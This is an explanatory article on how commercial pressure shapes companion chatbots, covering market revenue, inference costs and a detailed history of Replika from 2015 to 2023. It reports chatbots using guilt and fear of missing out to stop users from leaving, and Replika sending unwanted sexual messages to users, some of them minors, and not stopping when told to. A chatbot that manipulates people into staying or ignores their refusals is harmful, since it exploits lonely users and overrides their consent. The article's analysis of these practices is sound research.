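# How commercial pressure changes what companion chatbots are for

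## What companion chatbots are for, how they earn money and how their behaviour is changed

A companion chatbot is a program with a lasting character that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing relationship rather than a task. The user may treat the character as a friend, a confidant, a romantic partner or someone from a story, and the software keeps the relationship going by storing what the user has told it and bringing it up again. Replika, Character.AI, Talkie and China's XiaoIce are among the best known. The appeal of such programs predates the industry. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that turned users' sentences back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining companion chatbot* that people confided in it anyway. Products with millions of users came almost half a century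 later.

Several companies have launched a companion for one purpose, such as remembrance or self-reflection, and later sold romance, added advertising, removed features or closed the service. They made some of these changes for money and others in response to regulators, lawsuits or users, and often had more than one of these reasons. Telling the reasons apart requires knowing what the product was originally for, who was paying for it, and which part of the system the company changed.

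### Companions and assistants

A conversation with a companion chatbot has no natural end point, unlike a request to a task assistant for a recipe, which is finished once the recipe arrives. According to Rijo, a companion usually consists of a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce human-sounding replies) with a character description, a memory store and a set of human-like cues built around it. Court papers from a 2024 case over Character.AI listed such cues, including typing indicators, the occasional "um" and pauses that imitate a person composing an answer. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an article from the Berlin digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, gives an example of a chatbot using its memory. Six weeks after a Replika user mentioned that a friend was coming to stay, the chatbot asked whether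 the friend had got home all right.

General assistants have weaker forms of the same features, so they are hard to separate from companion chatbots. According to Rijo's summary, two American statutes make the distinction by function. California's Senate Bill 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's law is more concrete and covers systems that retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Both exempt customer-service bots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, defines companion chatbots by their design and marketing, but concludes that the distinction has little value for policy because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features, whatever the label.

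People also use chatbots labelled as general assistants for companionship. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 14% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes the same trend in Britain. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say such use is rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it makes up between 3.4% and 39.8% of all use of general assistants. The low figure counts companionship, role-play and emotional conversation in Anthropic data, while the high figure comes from OpenAI data and includes small talk. The range is probably so wide more because definitions of companionship differ than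 because people use the assistants differently.

### Four meanings of "purpose"

Article 3(12) of the European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The relevant use is the one described in the instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* notes that the concept comes from EU product safety law. Including advertising makes sense in that setting because buyers learn what a product is for at least as much from its packaging as from its manual.

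Suppose a company's terms of service describe a journal for self-reflection while its adverts show a flirting avatar. The adverts count, and the company cannot point to the terms alone. What users do, on the other hand, does not by itself alter the intended purpose. For a use that departs from it but follows from predictable human behaviour, the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". (Which duties a companion's provider then has depends on other articles.)

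So a companion chatbot's stated, designed and advertised purposes can differ from one another and from its actual use. The stated purpose is what the company says in its terms, its store listing and its interviews. The designed purpose is what the company trains the model to do and measures its success by. The advertised purpose is what the company promises potential users in its marketing. The actual use is what people do with the product. The Act's definition includes the stated and advertised purposes, covers the designed purpose only as far as the technical documentation records it, and leaves out actual use.

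Gaps between the four are easy to find. Deepsee.io, an advertising-quality firm whose research Rijo reports, found that 60% of the 4,346 companion apps it examined had store ratings open to minors. One girlfriend app used the identifier of a QR-code scanner. Developers enter both the rating and the identifier themselves. People can also use a app in ways that go well beyond what its developer set out to build. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter alone and read many of its chat logs, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that most chats were romantic or sexual role-play (*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy*, 2026).

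Designed purpose is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, whose work the Bureau describes, analysed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps. In 37.4% of the replies, the chatbot used guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure to keep the user there. A follow-up study found that such tactics raised engagement (how much people use a product, in messages, minutes or length of conversation) after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This is good evidence of what the products do but weaker evidence of what anyone designed them to do, since a model that has learned from human love letters and melodrama may well pressure users to stay even if nobody instructed it to.

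A change of purpose is a lasting shift in what a company designs, trains or sells a product to do, whether or not the company announces it. If users flirt with a study assistant, its purpose doesn't change until the company responds, for example by training the next version to flirt back.

Companies have a commercial reason to let companion chatbots serve several purposes. In a scan of 110 platforms by Qian and colleagues, visitors used products that mixed friendship, practical help and romance about 16 times a month, compared with three times for purely romantic or sexual products and two or three for emotional support products. The figures come from web traffic in early 2025 and cover phone apps poorly. The mixed group also includes Character.AI and Snapchat's chatbot, so a few very large platforms may account for part of the difference.

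### The size of the market

Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps 2026 Report* (2026) puts the revenue of companion apps at $150 million for the first quarter of 2026. According to Digital Today's report on the firm's data, that was about 30% more than in the previous quarter, the fastest growth of any kind of generative AI app. In June, Sensor Tower (2026) expected people to spend more than $4 billion inside AI apps of all kinds in the first half of the year. Companion apps would account for 7 or 8% of that if their second quarter resembled the first. These figures cover only in-app purchases, not advertising income or payments on the web, for which nobody seems to have a reliable total.

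Other firms' counts differ because they define the category differently. Appfigures, in data that Rijo cites, found $82 million in revenue in the first half of 2025 and 337 apps earning any revenue, with the top tenth of those apps taking 89% of it. The Bureau repeats a much larger estimate of £1.3 billion for the United Kingdom alone in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Appfigures' figure of $221 million in consumer spending worldwide up to July 2025, unless the British estimate includes much besides companion apps.

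### Who pays

Most companion chatbots are freemium products, which offer basic use for free and charge for some features. Character.AI's paid tier, for instance, costs $9.99 a month. Fewer than 5% of users across the category subscribe, according to the Deepsee.io research, so companies must earn money from the rest some other way or serve them at a loss.

Companion apps can also earn money by selling small things often. Maoxiang, a companion app from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, sells a monthly pass for 25 yuan, a virtual currency called "cat food" at one yuan per hundred, and story chapters. Huxiu's *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026) mentions a user who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. Maoxiang has had between one and two million active users in most months, while Doubao, ByteDance's general assistant, has more than 200 million a day. But Maoxiang earned more than Doubao on Apple's Chinese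 app store in the first quarter of 2026.

Advertising earns money from users who never pay. The best figures come from the draft prospectus that the Chinese company MiniMax published before its Hong Kong listing, which breaks down the income of its companion app Talkie and the Chinese version, Xingye. The two apps had no advertising income in 2023. In 2024 adverts brought in $14.6 million of their $19.5 million income, or three-quarters. The share fell to 60% in the first nine months of 2025 as subscriptions grew. Advertising firms have begun to sell advertising space inside chatbot conversations as well as around them. Rijo reports that one of them, Kontext, raised $10 million for this in April 2025.

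A company can also license its technology to a larger one, as Character.AI did with Google in 2024 for roughly $2.7 billion. Investors may also cover a company's losses for years. MiniMax raised about $390 million in its August 2025 round, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, after a year in which its total revenue was $30.5 million. This funding lets a company run a free product at a loss, but investors want growth in return, which pushes the company to add users even when each one costs more than they bring in.

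A companion chatbot inside a larger firm has to compete with other products for attention. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that consumer products fell from 69.7% of revenue to 36.6% in a year, although revenue from them doubled. The announcement gives no separate figure for Talkie.

### Why a busy free user is expensive

A chatbot has to compute every reply afresh, so the cost of computing replies, called the inference cost, grows with use. Another minute of scrolling, by contrast, costs a social network almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) makes the same point about companion apps in general. At MiniMax, inference made up 97% of the cost of sales in 2024. The gross margin on its consumer products, which include a video generator as well as Talkie, rose from -8.1% in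 2024 to 4.7% in the first nine months of 2025, when the margin on its services for businesses was 69.4%.

In an example with invented numbers, a companion has 1,000 users, 5% of them pay $10 a month, and each message costs the company $0.001. Subscription income is 50 × $10 = $500 a month, however many messages users send. If each user sends *m* messages a month, the cost is 1,000 × *m* × $0.001, or *m* dollars. The company breaks even at 500 messages per user, and every message beyond that adds to its loss. The last column of the table also includes advertising income of $0.0015 per message.

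| Messages per user per month | Computing cost | Result with subscriptions only | Result with adverts as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | $300 | +$200 | +$650 |
| 500 | $500 | $0 | +$750 |
| 900 | $900 | −$400 | +$950 |

With subscriptions alone, more engagement helps the company only if it persuades more people to pay. Going from 300 messages to 600 would double the cost to $600, and the paying share would have to rise from 5% to 8% to keep the original $200 surplus. If adverts earn more per message than the message costs, the company gains from every extra message, whether or not the user ever subscribes. If they earn less, they only reduce the share of users who must pay for the company to break even. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports the bankruptcy filing of Character.AI, whose computing bill once reached $10 million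 a month while subscription income peaked at $2.8 million, according to Huxiu.

This arithmetic explains why two developers gave the Bureau seemingly contradictory aims. Noé Campo, who runs a small companion site called Seewa AI, said that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible". His site gives users ten free messages a day. It lets them design a character for free, then asks for money when they click "create", and it emails inactive users with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Campo needs users to become attached but cannot afford to give them much free conversation. Luong said the aim was to "just maximise engagement", and his average user spent about 30 minutes a day on OpenCharacter. But his users could bring their own AI models, which presumably spared him a good part of the computing bill.

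### Where a company can change the behaviour

JCOTS mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and hard-coded guardrails as ways developers constrain a model. With a companion chatbot, the price and the interface also shape the user's relationship with it.

| Point of change | What the company alters | How fast | What the user can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | The large model that writes the replies | Months to train one; a switch to a finished model can happen overnight | A version name, if the company gives one |
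| Further training | The model's habits, through extra examples or feedback | Days to weeks | Only the effect: a different tone or different interests |
| Reward model | The scores that mark some replies as better than others | Overnight if it picks among candidate replies; a new training run if it trains the chatbot | Only the effect |
| System prompt | Standing instructions on character, manner and limits | Overnight | Usually only the effect, which may be abrupt |
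| Output filter | A separate check that blocks or replaces certain replies | Overnight | Refusals, stock phrases, sudden changes of subject |
| Paywall | Which features and how many messages are free | Overnight | The new limit or price |
| Interface | Avatars, buttons, notifications, adverts | Overnight on the web, sometimes days in an app store | Nearly everything |

The most visible changes are therefore mostly those that leave the model alone. Companies may change the model itself without announcing it, or with an announcement that tells users little. In early 2026 MiniMax moved both Talkie and Xingye to a new model, M2 Her. In text relayed by the brokerage Futu, the company promised "more natural and personalized conversational experiences", but users can't tell from that whether a particular character will still behave as it did.

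Different kinds of changes look much alike to users. If a companion was affectionate in the evening and is cold the next morning, the company may have added a new filter, changed the prompt or moved the companion to a model that is cheaper to run. JCOTS adds that even developers often cannot say with certainty how a model arrived at a given reply. Users' reports can establish that a companion changed and roughly when, but finding out why usually requires the company's own statements or records.

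## Replika from 2015 to 2022: from a memorial chatbot to paid romance

Replika is one of the oldest companion chatbots still on sale. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has told its history in many interviews, but a former head of AI at the company contradicts her on how it came to sell sexual content. One of its engineers has also described how the company trained its model.

### From restaurant tips to a dead friend's messages

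Kuyda was a lifestyle reporter in Moscow before she founded Luka, a San Francisco start-up that offered a chatbot as a virtual assistant. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a podcast interview from early 2023, she traced her interest in companionship to an earlier prototype for a bank, which her team took around small Russian towns. A woman who worked in a glass factory cried and told them that no one talked to her this way. Kuyda decided that human feelings might matter more to such a product than the technology. She told this story long after Replika had succeeded, so hindsight may have shaped it.

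In late 2015 a hit-and-run driver in Moscow killed Kuyda's close friend Roman Mazurenko, who was 34. According to Quartz (2017), she fed the thousands of messages she had from him into a neural network built by Google, using the chatbot structure her team had developed for the assistant. The program answered in Mazurenko's manner, and Luka put it in its app for anyone to talk to. His mother felt she was getting to know him better through it. Longreads' *Speak, Memory* (2016) quotes her as saying it gave "the illusion that he's here now". Strangers wrote to Luka asking for a bot of someone they had lost, or of themselves.

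These requests persuaded Kuyda to change the company's business. "I don't want to build a weather bot or a restaurant recommendation bot," she told Quartz. She also had commercial reasons. According to *The Man of Your Dreams*, a 2023 article in The Cut, her earlier bots had failed, and the response to the new one convinced her that she had a "hundred-billion-dollar company".

### A copy of the user becomes a friend

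Unlike the memorial chatbot, the Replika app that Luka released on 13 March 2017 contained nobody's messages. The two are easy to confuse, and Kuyda herself told a Reuters reporter that Replika was originally meant to bring back a friend she had lost (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). Each Replika began as a blank slate, and users trained it to talk like them by answering questions that Luka had worked out with psychologists. In a "daily session", it asked about the best part of the day and had users rate their mood from 1 to 10. Other people could then chat with the copy.

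Luka had several purposes for this copy. A 2016 Verge article, which Best Practice AI quotes, called Replika "a hybrid of a diary and a personal assistant" and reported that Kuyda hoped it would one day negotiate the cable bill. Kuyda told Quartz that she used it as "a tool for introspection and journaling". She also said she was building it for her 17-year-old self, so that a lonely girl would know she was not alone. Luka marketed the app from the start as the "AI companion who cares".

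Companionship became the main one of these purposes. Early users wrote to Luka that they had few friends or that nobody else listened to them, and one who had been considering suicide said that talking to the bot had been a rare bright spot. The MIT Press Reader's *Chatting With the Dead* reports more than two million downloads since the second half of 2017 and describes Kuyda working to make the bot more of a "virtual friend". This first change of purpose, from a copy of the user to a separate character, seems to have followed what users wanted. The paid extras at launch were conversations designed, according to Kuyda, by clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley, and romance was not yet for sale.

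### How romance entered

Kuyda has said that the company noticed users forming romantic relationships with their Replikas in 2018 and that its first reaction was to stop it. According to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, the company changed its mind after users said that romantic conversations helped them with loneliness and sadness. According to The Cut's article, people were using the app for sex earlier, "almost immediately" after the launch. Both accounts can be true, since the company may have taken a year to notice.

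Users' accounts make the explanation plausible. Most of the regular users who spoke to Vice for *'My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me'* (2023) said that Replika helped with their mental health, and one married man said his conversations with it had taught him to value his wife more. Because these users had chosen to stay with the app, their accounts can't show how often romance helped.

Romance seems to have been foreseeable. Kuyda told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that it "took us a little bit by surprise", partly because women ran the company, its product team and its growth team. Yet she told The Cut, "We wanted to build *Her*", referring to the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant. Joi, the holographic girlfriend in *Blade Runner 2049*, inspired Replika's augmented-reality feature, which places the avatar in the user's room. On the podcast, Kuyda called Joi a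 "friend companion" but conceded that the company "should have known better", since films about AI so often portray a man falling in love with a machine.

Users started the romance with Replika, and Luka's tolerance of it in 2018 did not by itself change what the company designed or sold. By 2020, however, Luka had made romance a feature of the app by adding relationship options that let users tell the program to behave as a partner.

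### What the model would say

Over the same period Luka was changing how the bot produced its replies, beginning around 2018 with a generative system called CakeChat. Kuyda has said that most of the emotional dialogue was scripted in the early days, while by February 2023 a model generated 80 to 90% of the dialogue. With a generative model, the bot could flirt without anyone writing flirtatious lines for it, because the model continues whatever the user begins, including a kiss. The company also couldn't know in advance what the bot would say. The technology therefore became able to sustain a romance at about the time the company says it noticed one.

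In 2020 Luka joined the test programme for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Luka sent each conversation to OpenAI as a dialogue between two people for the model to continue. In a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Replika engineer Fedorenko lists three drawbacks: Luka had to pay, could not experiment on the model directly, and had to comply with OpenAI's terms of use. Fedorenko doesn't say which terms caused trouble. The Decoder suggests OpenAI's limits on sexual content as a possible reason for the move away from OpenAI, but Luka's stated reasons were faster development and better control.

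Luka's replacement was GPT-2, an older and smaller model that anyone could download. The engineers trained it further on Twitter conversations, then on the replies from OpenAI's model that Replika users had marked with a thumbs up. They judged each version by the share of its replies that received a thumbs up, and the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's model on that measure. The finished system handled 200 requests a second and generated ten candidate replies for each.

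Training a model on approval can make it more flirtatious even if most users don't want that. As an example with invented numbers, say 40% of users want romance and approve of a flirtatious reply 90% of the time, while the other 60% approve of it only 30% of the time. Everyone approves of a neutral reply half the time. The flirtatious reply then gets 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54% approval, more than the neutral reply, which most users prefer. A model can avoid this if it can tell from the conversation which group a user belongs to. But Luka had limited the model's input to about 100 tokens, or perhaps 75 words of English, to save computing power, so the model had little text to judge from. Nobody outside the company has shown that approval training had this effect on Replika.

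The training target also differed from the one Kuyda describes. She told The Cut that Replika trains its models "to optimize for happiness", which the company measures with questionnaires about loneliness. According to an undated post on Replika's blog, the company asks users how a conversation made them feel and monitors the totals to improve the experience, but it fine-tunes the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may well approve of replies that make them happy, but they can also enjoy a reply that does nothing for their loneliness.

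### The price of a relationship

Luka probably began charging for romance in late 2020. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health from Replika's forum on Reddit, written between 2017 and April 2021. They found the greatest disruption in late 2020, when users reported that the company had moved many free features into its subscription, Replika Pro. The paper doesn't list the features, but in an undated reply to a complaint on Replika's App Store page, Luka wrote, "We have moved romantic role-play & romantic options to Pro". The reply and the users' reports probably describe the same change.

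Luka's stated reason in that reply was that romance is "part of a change in relationship 'status'". This explains how the paywall worked but not why the company wanted one. Free users kept the status of friend, and subscribers could choose others. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists partner, spouse, sibling and mentor, and gives the prices as $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life. An engagement ring for the avatar cost another $20.

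Some users who could not afford Pro wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, and a few mentioned self-harm or suicide. Others defended the developers and accepted that the app needed income. Every generated reply did cost Luka money, whether or not the user paid. That was a reason to charge for something, but Luka chose to charge for romance, which users already had and did not want to lose, and this was the first change to Replika clearly driven by revenue.

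Replika's paid features, which included voice calls and augmented reality as well as relationships, brought in $35 million in 2022, according to The Cut's article. Estimates of how many people paid vary widely, though they all give a total of about two million users.

| Source | Paying users | Income per paying user, if all of them shared the $35 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Cut's article, 2023 | 5%, or 100,000 | $350 |
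| Reuters, March 2023 | 250,000 | $140 |
| Fortune, July 2023 | 500,000 | $70 |

The Fortune count, from Kahn (2023), *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*, implies that the average subscriber spent almost exactly the price of a yearly subscription. The Reuters count is plausible if many users paid monthly or bought lifetime access. The 5% figure is hard to believe because it would mean the average subscriber spent more in a year than lifetime access cost.

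The share of users in romantic relationships with their chatbots is also uncertain. Kuyda said in early 2023 that about 40% of users wanted a romantic partner, and De Freitas and colleagues put the share in such a relationship at roughly half. Even by the highest estimate, though, only a quarter of users paid, and only paying users could set the romantic status. The two larger figures must therefore include people who wanted a romance or had one without the label, or describe only subscribers. The Cut reported that most subscribers chose a romantic status, which fits the paywall better. This also matters more commercially, because it means that most paying users had a romantic companion.

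According to Business Insider, Kuyda has also said that only a small portion of people used the app as an "adult toy". This is consistent with the other figures, because users can have a romantic relationship with a chatbot without erotic roleplay (ERP), in which user and chatbot act out sexual or romantic scenes in text. Luka has published no count of ERP use that would confirm or refute Kuyda's claim.

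### Unwanted advances

Some users who had not asked for romance received sexual messages from their Replikas. According to a later Vice article, users began to complain in 2021 that the chatbots had become sexually aggressive and would not stop when told to. Those complaining included users of the free version and people who had told the app they were under age. By January 2023 the App Store page had dozens of one-star reviews about this. One reviewer, who claimed to be a minor, wrote that the chatbot had said it wanted to touch them in "private areas". A woman who had survived rape told Vice that her first Replika said it had dreamed of raping her. She had downloaded the app after seeing it advertised as a companion that would not judge her.

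The timing suggests that the advertising wasn't the original cause. The complaints began about a year before the sexual adverts, around the time that Luka moved to its own model, trained on users' approval. The paywall was also new then, so the timing doesn't prove that the training was responsible. But if the model had learned to flirt from the whole user base, there is no obvious reason why it would have treated free and paid accounts differently. L.C. Kent, who joined in 2021, told Vice that he had tried to teach his Replika by telling it that he was uncomfortable, and that it seemed to respond by making him more uncomfortable. He didn't know that he could type a command to make it stop.

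The flirting may have come from the model without anyone at Luka planning it, but the company could profit from it by charging users to take the romance further. Vice's reporter, who used Replika for about a month, began on the free version, where the chatbot flirted aggressively and proposed romantic roleplay several times. *I tried the Replika AI companion and can see why users are falling hard* (2023), in The Conversation, describes its writer's impression that his free Replika was also flirting with him. When he asked whether it had deeper romantic feelings, it told him that he would need a yearly subscription to continue down that path.

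### The adverts of 2022 and early 2023

During 2022 Luka began openly advertising Replika's sexual content on Instagram and TikTok. Some adverts used the crude cartoon faces popular on the message board 4chan. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic roleplay phenomenon* quotes adverts its writer saw late that year, which promised "NSFW pics" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual) and "hot roleplay". Other adverts portrayed users as lonely and implied that they could find sexual fulfilment by paying for erotic roleplay or "spicy selfies", pictures of the avatar in lingerie.

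The selfies seem to have been made to sell subscriptions. Users complained that the pictures never showed a face and looked nothing like their own Replikas, and one found that they came from a stock of illustrations sorted by skin colour and pose. Even a subscriber who had bought Pro for sexting thought the feature "hastily put together". Luka offered female selfies months before male ones, although half its users were women. Kuyda told The Cut that adverts with female avatars brought in more subscribers than those with male ones. This suggests that Luka was building more for the customers its adverts attracted than for its existing users.

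Luka played down the campaign. On 3 February 2023, a Reddit account that claimed to be Kuyda's replied to a post criticising the adverts. According to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023), the account wrote that they were no longer running and that "we tested that and the test was unfortunate". A spokesperson told PC Gamer that a single advert about romance had run for less than two weeks. Kuyda told Reuters that the company had briefly advertised NSFW pictures alongside a short experiment with "hot selfies". She said she did not consider the selfies sexual because the avatars were not fully naked.

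PC Gamer's writer saw a campaign in several formats, which doesn't fit the description of a single advert. The adverts may still have been a test, since companies do test adverts and drop the bad ones. Luka had already been selling paid romance for about two years, so that business didn't depend on the campaign.

### "Never positioned"

Kuyda's broader defence was that Replika had never "positioned" itself as an app for sexual roleplay, as TheGamer reported from her February 2023 interview with Vice. She also told Vice that the original idea, a companion and a mirror for one's own thoughts, "never changed". The company's wording at different dates gives her some support.

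| Date | The company's words | Where they appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | "AI companion who cares" | Launch marketing |
| 2022 | "a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved" | Product description |
| Late 2022 | "NSFW pics", "hot roleplay" | Social media adverts |
| February 2023 | "safe companionship, friendship, and even romance" | Spokesperson's statement |
| April 2024 | "your friend, romantic partner or mentor" | App Store page |

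Kuyda's claim about how Luka positioned Replika is fair for the early years but not for 2022. Luka's general descriptions always put friendship first, and Kuyda said that most of its adverts did too, so someone who read only those would not have expected erotic roleplay. But a company also positions a product by what it charges for, and from about the end of 2020 users could have Replika as a friend for free but had to pay to have it as a lover. The sexual adverts, however briefly they ran, would also count under the definition of intended purpose in the European Union's AI Act, which became law later.

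Artem Rodichev, who worked at Replika for seven years and was its head of AI, told Reuters that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model. He said the company encouraged them once it realised that they could increase subscriptions. Rodichev now runs another chatbot company, Ex-human, so he has an interest in how people see Replika, but he was also in a position to know. He and Kuyda agree that users started this use of the app. They disagree about what the company did next, and the paywall, the selfies and the adverts support Rodichev's account. When Luka removed ERP in February 2023, it had advertised the feature within the past few months, and many subscribers had paid for it a year in advance.

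## Replika from 2023 to 2026: erotic roleplay removed, partly restored and investigated

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. At about the same time, Replikas worldwide began refusing erotic roleplay. Kuyda denied any connection, but in 2025 the Garante published the contents of letters from Luka that make her denial harder to accept in full.

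### What the Italian order required

The Garante signed the order on 2 February and announced it the next day. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), was based on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has no rule against sexual conversations between adults and chatbots. The Garante's main concern was children. Journalists who tested the app had reported that it gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante confirmed that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that the app did not block users who said they were under age. It also found that Luka's privacy policy did not explain what happened to children's data. Luka could not claim a contract as its legal ground for using that data, because minors in Italy cannot enter into one.

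Luka presented Replika as a way to calm anxiety, learn to cope with stress and find love. The Garante held this description against the company, reasoning that a product that affects people's moods could increase the risks to emotionally fragile people.

Luka had to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately and report within 20 days on what it had done. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so the order amounted to a ban there, and Luka complied by blocking its app and website in Italy. The order did not apply to users elsewhere, and it did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay, even in Italy.

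The conditions for lifting the ban were similar, and an adult-only Replika with erotic roleplay could have met all of them. According to Garante privacy's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the regulator suspended the order on 22 June 2023 on six conditions. Luka had to show Italians an updated privacy policy before they registered, ask for their age, stop rejected minors from entering another date of birth, and make it easy for users to exercise their data rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping out under-18s and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

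### Seven weeks without erotic roleplay

Luka gave no warning of the change, so users learned of it from their Replikas. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had designated his Replika, Lily Rose, as his wife, found in early February that she was rebuffing him. According to Tong, Replikas now answered sexual suggestions with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." Luka had put new filters on the chatbot's replies, and some users said on Reddit that the filters also reacted to non-erotic conversations. Butterworth sometimes saw Lily Rose briefly return to her old behavior. He attributed this to updates, which would fit with Luka still adjusting the filters.

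Kuyda later confirmed the filters and told users they would stay. She said it was difficult to make an unfiltered chatbot safe for everyone and, according to The Decoder, added that "right now, we don't see that we can do it". In March she told Tong that Luka meant to draw the line at "PG-13 romance", referring to the American film rating for content that may be unsuitable for children under 13. Users posted screenshots of their Replikas turning them down and demanded the old version back, and some sought refunds. One told Tong that the company had "lobotomized" his Replika. Researchers later studied these users' reactions.

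### Why Luka removed it

Kuyda said that the filters had been in the works long before the Italian order. The timing gives reason to doubt this, and so do the penalties that Luka could have faced if other European authorities had followed Italy. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for infringements of this kind. Replika's paid features had brought in $35 million in 2022, and 4% of that is $1.4 million, so the maximum fine for Luka was €20 million, more than half of that year's income. Losing Italy alone would have mattered much less. Luka later told the Garante that its Italian users were a minimal portion of the total.

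Luka also gave different audiences different accounts of its limits on sexual content.

| Date in 2023 | Audience | What Luka or Kuyda said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Press | The filters were in the works long before the Italian order |
| 18 March | Reuters | The removal had nothing to do with Italy or investors; Kuyda wanted to set safety and ethical standards |
| 24 March | Users | Existing users could have "their partners back exactly the way they were" |
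| 31 March | The Garante | Luka had restricted sexual conversations to users active on 1 February |
| 14 June | The Garante | Users in Italy would be able to buy a romantic version without sexual content |

Luka listed the restriction among its responses to the Garante's order in the letter of 31 March, less than two weeks after Kuyda had told Reuters that the removal had nothing to do with Italy. The letter doesn't prove that the order caused the removal, because Luka was asking the Garante to lift the ban and had good reason to present any limit on sexual content as a concession, including one it had planned for other reasons.

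The cut-off date of 1 February is equally ambiguous. It was the day before the Garante signed the order, which would fit an update that was already under way. But a company might also have chosen a date close to that one to show that users who joined after the order could not access the feature.

Kuyda's explanation that the change was for safety has some support. Users had complained of unwanted sexual messages since 2021, and some said they were minors. But removing erotic roleplay for every paying adult was a roundabout way to protect children when Luka wasn't checking ages. According to the Garante, Luka introduced age checks only after the order. Luka also restored the earlier version for long-standing users within two months, so it can't have thought that version was too dangerous for anyone to use.

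Reputation may have mattered as much. In January 2023 Vice had published its article on users who felt sexually harassed by their Replikas, and ChatGPT's release two months earlier had drawn enormous attention to chatbots. Luka wrote on Reddit that AI was "in the spotlight" and that, as a pioneer, the company had to "set the bar" for the ethics of AI companions.

Investors care about reputation too. Andrew Artz of the venture capital fund Dark Arts told Tong that many leading funds won't invest in "vice" businesses such as pornography. Tong reported that Character.AI raised more than $200 million soon after removing pornographic content from its app, although the company says it never supported such content. This suggests a possible motive for Luka to remove erotic roleplay, but doesn't show that an investor asked it to. Two members of Luka's board, from Khosla Ventures and ACME Capital,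 did not answer Tong's questions about the change.

The evidence that app stores pressured Luka is weaker still. Apple prohibits overtly sexual material in its store, and the Garante noted that users had complained about Replika's sexual content in store reviews. But nobody has shown that Apple or Google demanded the removal, and both continued to carry the app after Luka restored erotic roleplay for some users.

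Luka probably had several of these reasons to restrict Replika before February, and the Italian order then made delay riskier. If so, Kuyda could be right that the filters were already planned, but is probably wrong that the order played no part. Subscription income seems an unlikely motive, since most subscribers had chosen a romantic status and Luka was removing something many had paid for.

### Back, for those who had joined in time

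On the evening of 24 March, six days after Tong's article, Kuyda announced on Facebook that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. According to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), she said the only way to make up for what some existing users had lost was to give them back their partners unchanged. Butterworth read the news on Reddit and switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning. He said she was immediately sexual again and that it felt "wonderful to have her back".

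The next day Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched. The option was less than a day old, so this figure may understate demand. If all two million Replika users were eligible, 1 to 3% would be 20,000 to 60,000 people. Luka later told the Garante that all its adult content was behind the paywall. If so, it is fairer to compare those numbers with the 250,000 paying subscribers, of whom they would be 8 to 24%.

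Luka decided eligibility by the date users had joined, regardless of what they had bought or what the adverts had promised. Someone who joined on 31 January and never flirted with their Replika could have the old version, but someone who bought a yearly subscription on 2 February after seeing one of that winter's sexual adverts could not. Kuyda justified the exception by the harm of breaking up an existing relationship. She did not concede that Luka had sold erotic roleplay and therefore owed it to its customers. Conceding this would have contradicted her statement to Tong that "we never promised any adult content".

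Even long-standing users in Italy did not get erotic roleplay back, because Luka was still blocking the whole country. In June it promised the Garante that Italian users would not be able to have any sexual conversations once Replika returned. These users were presumably no less attached to their chatbots than users elsewhere, but in Italy Luka put the regulator's concerns first.

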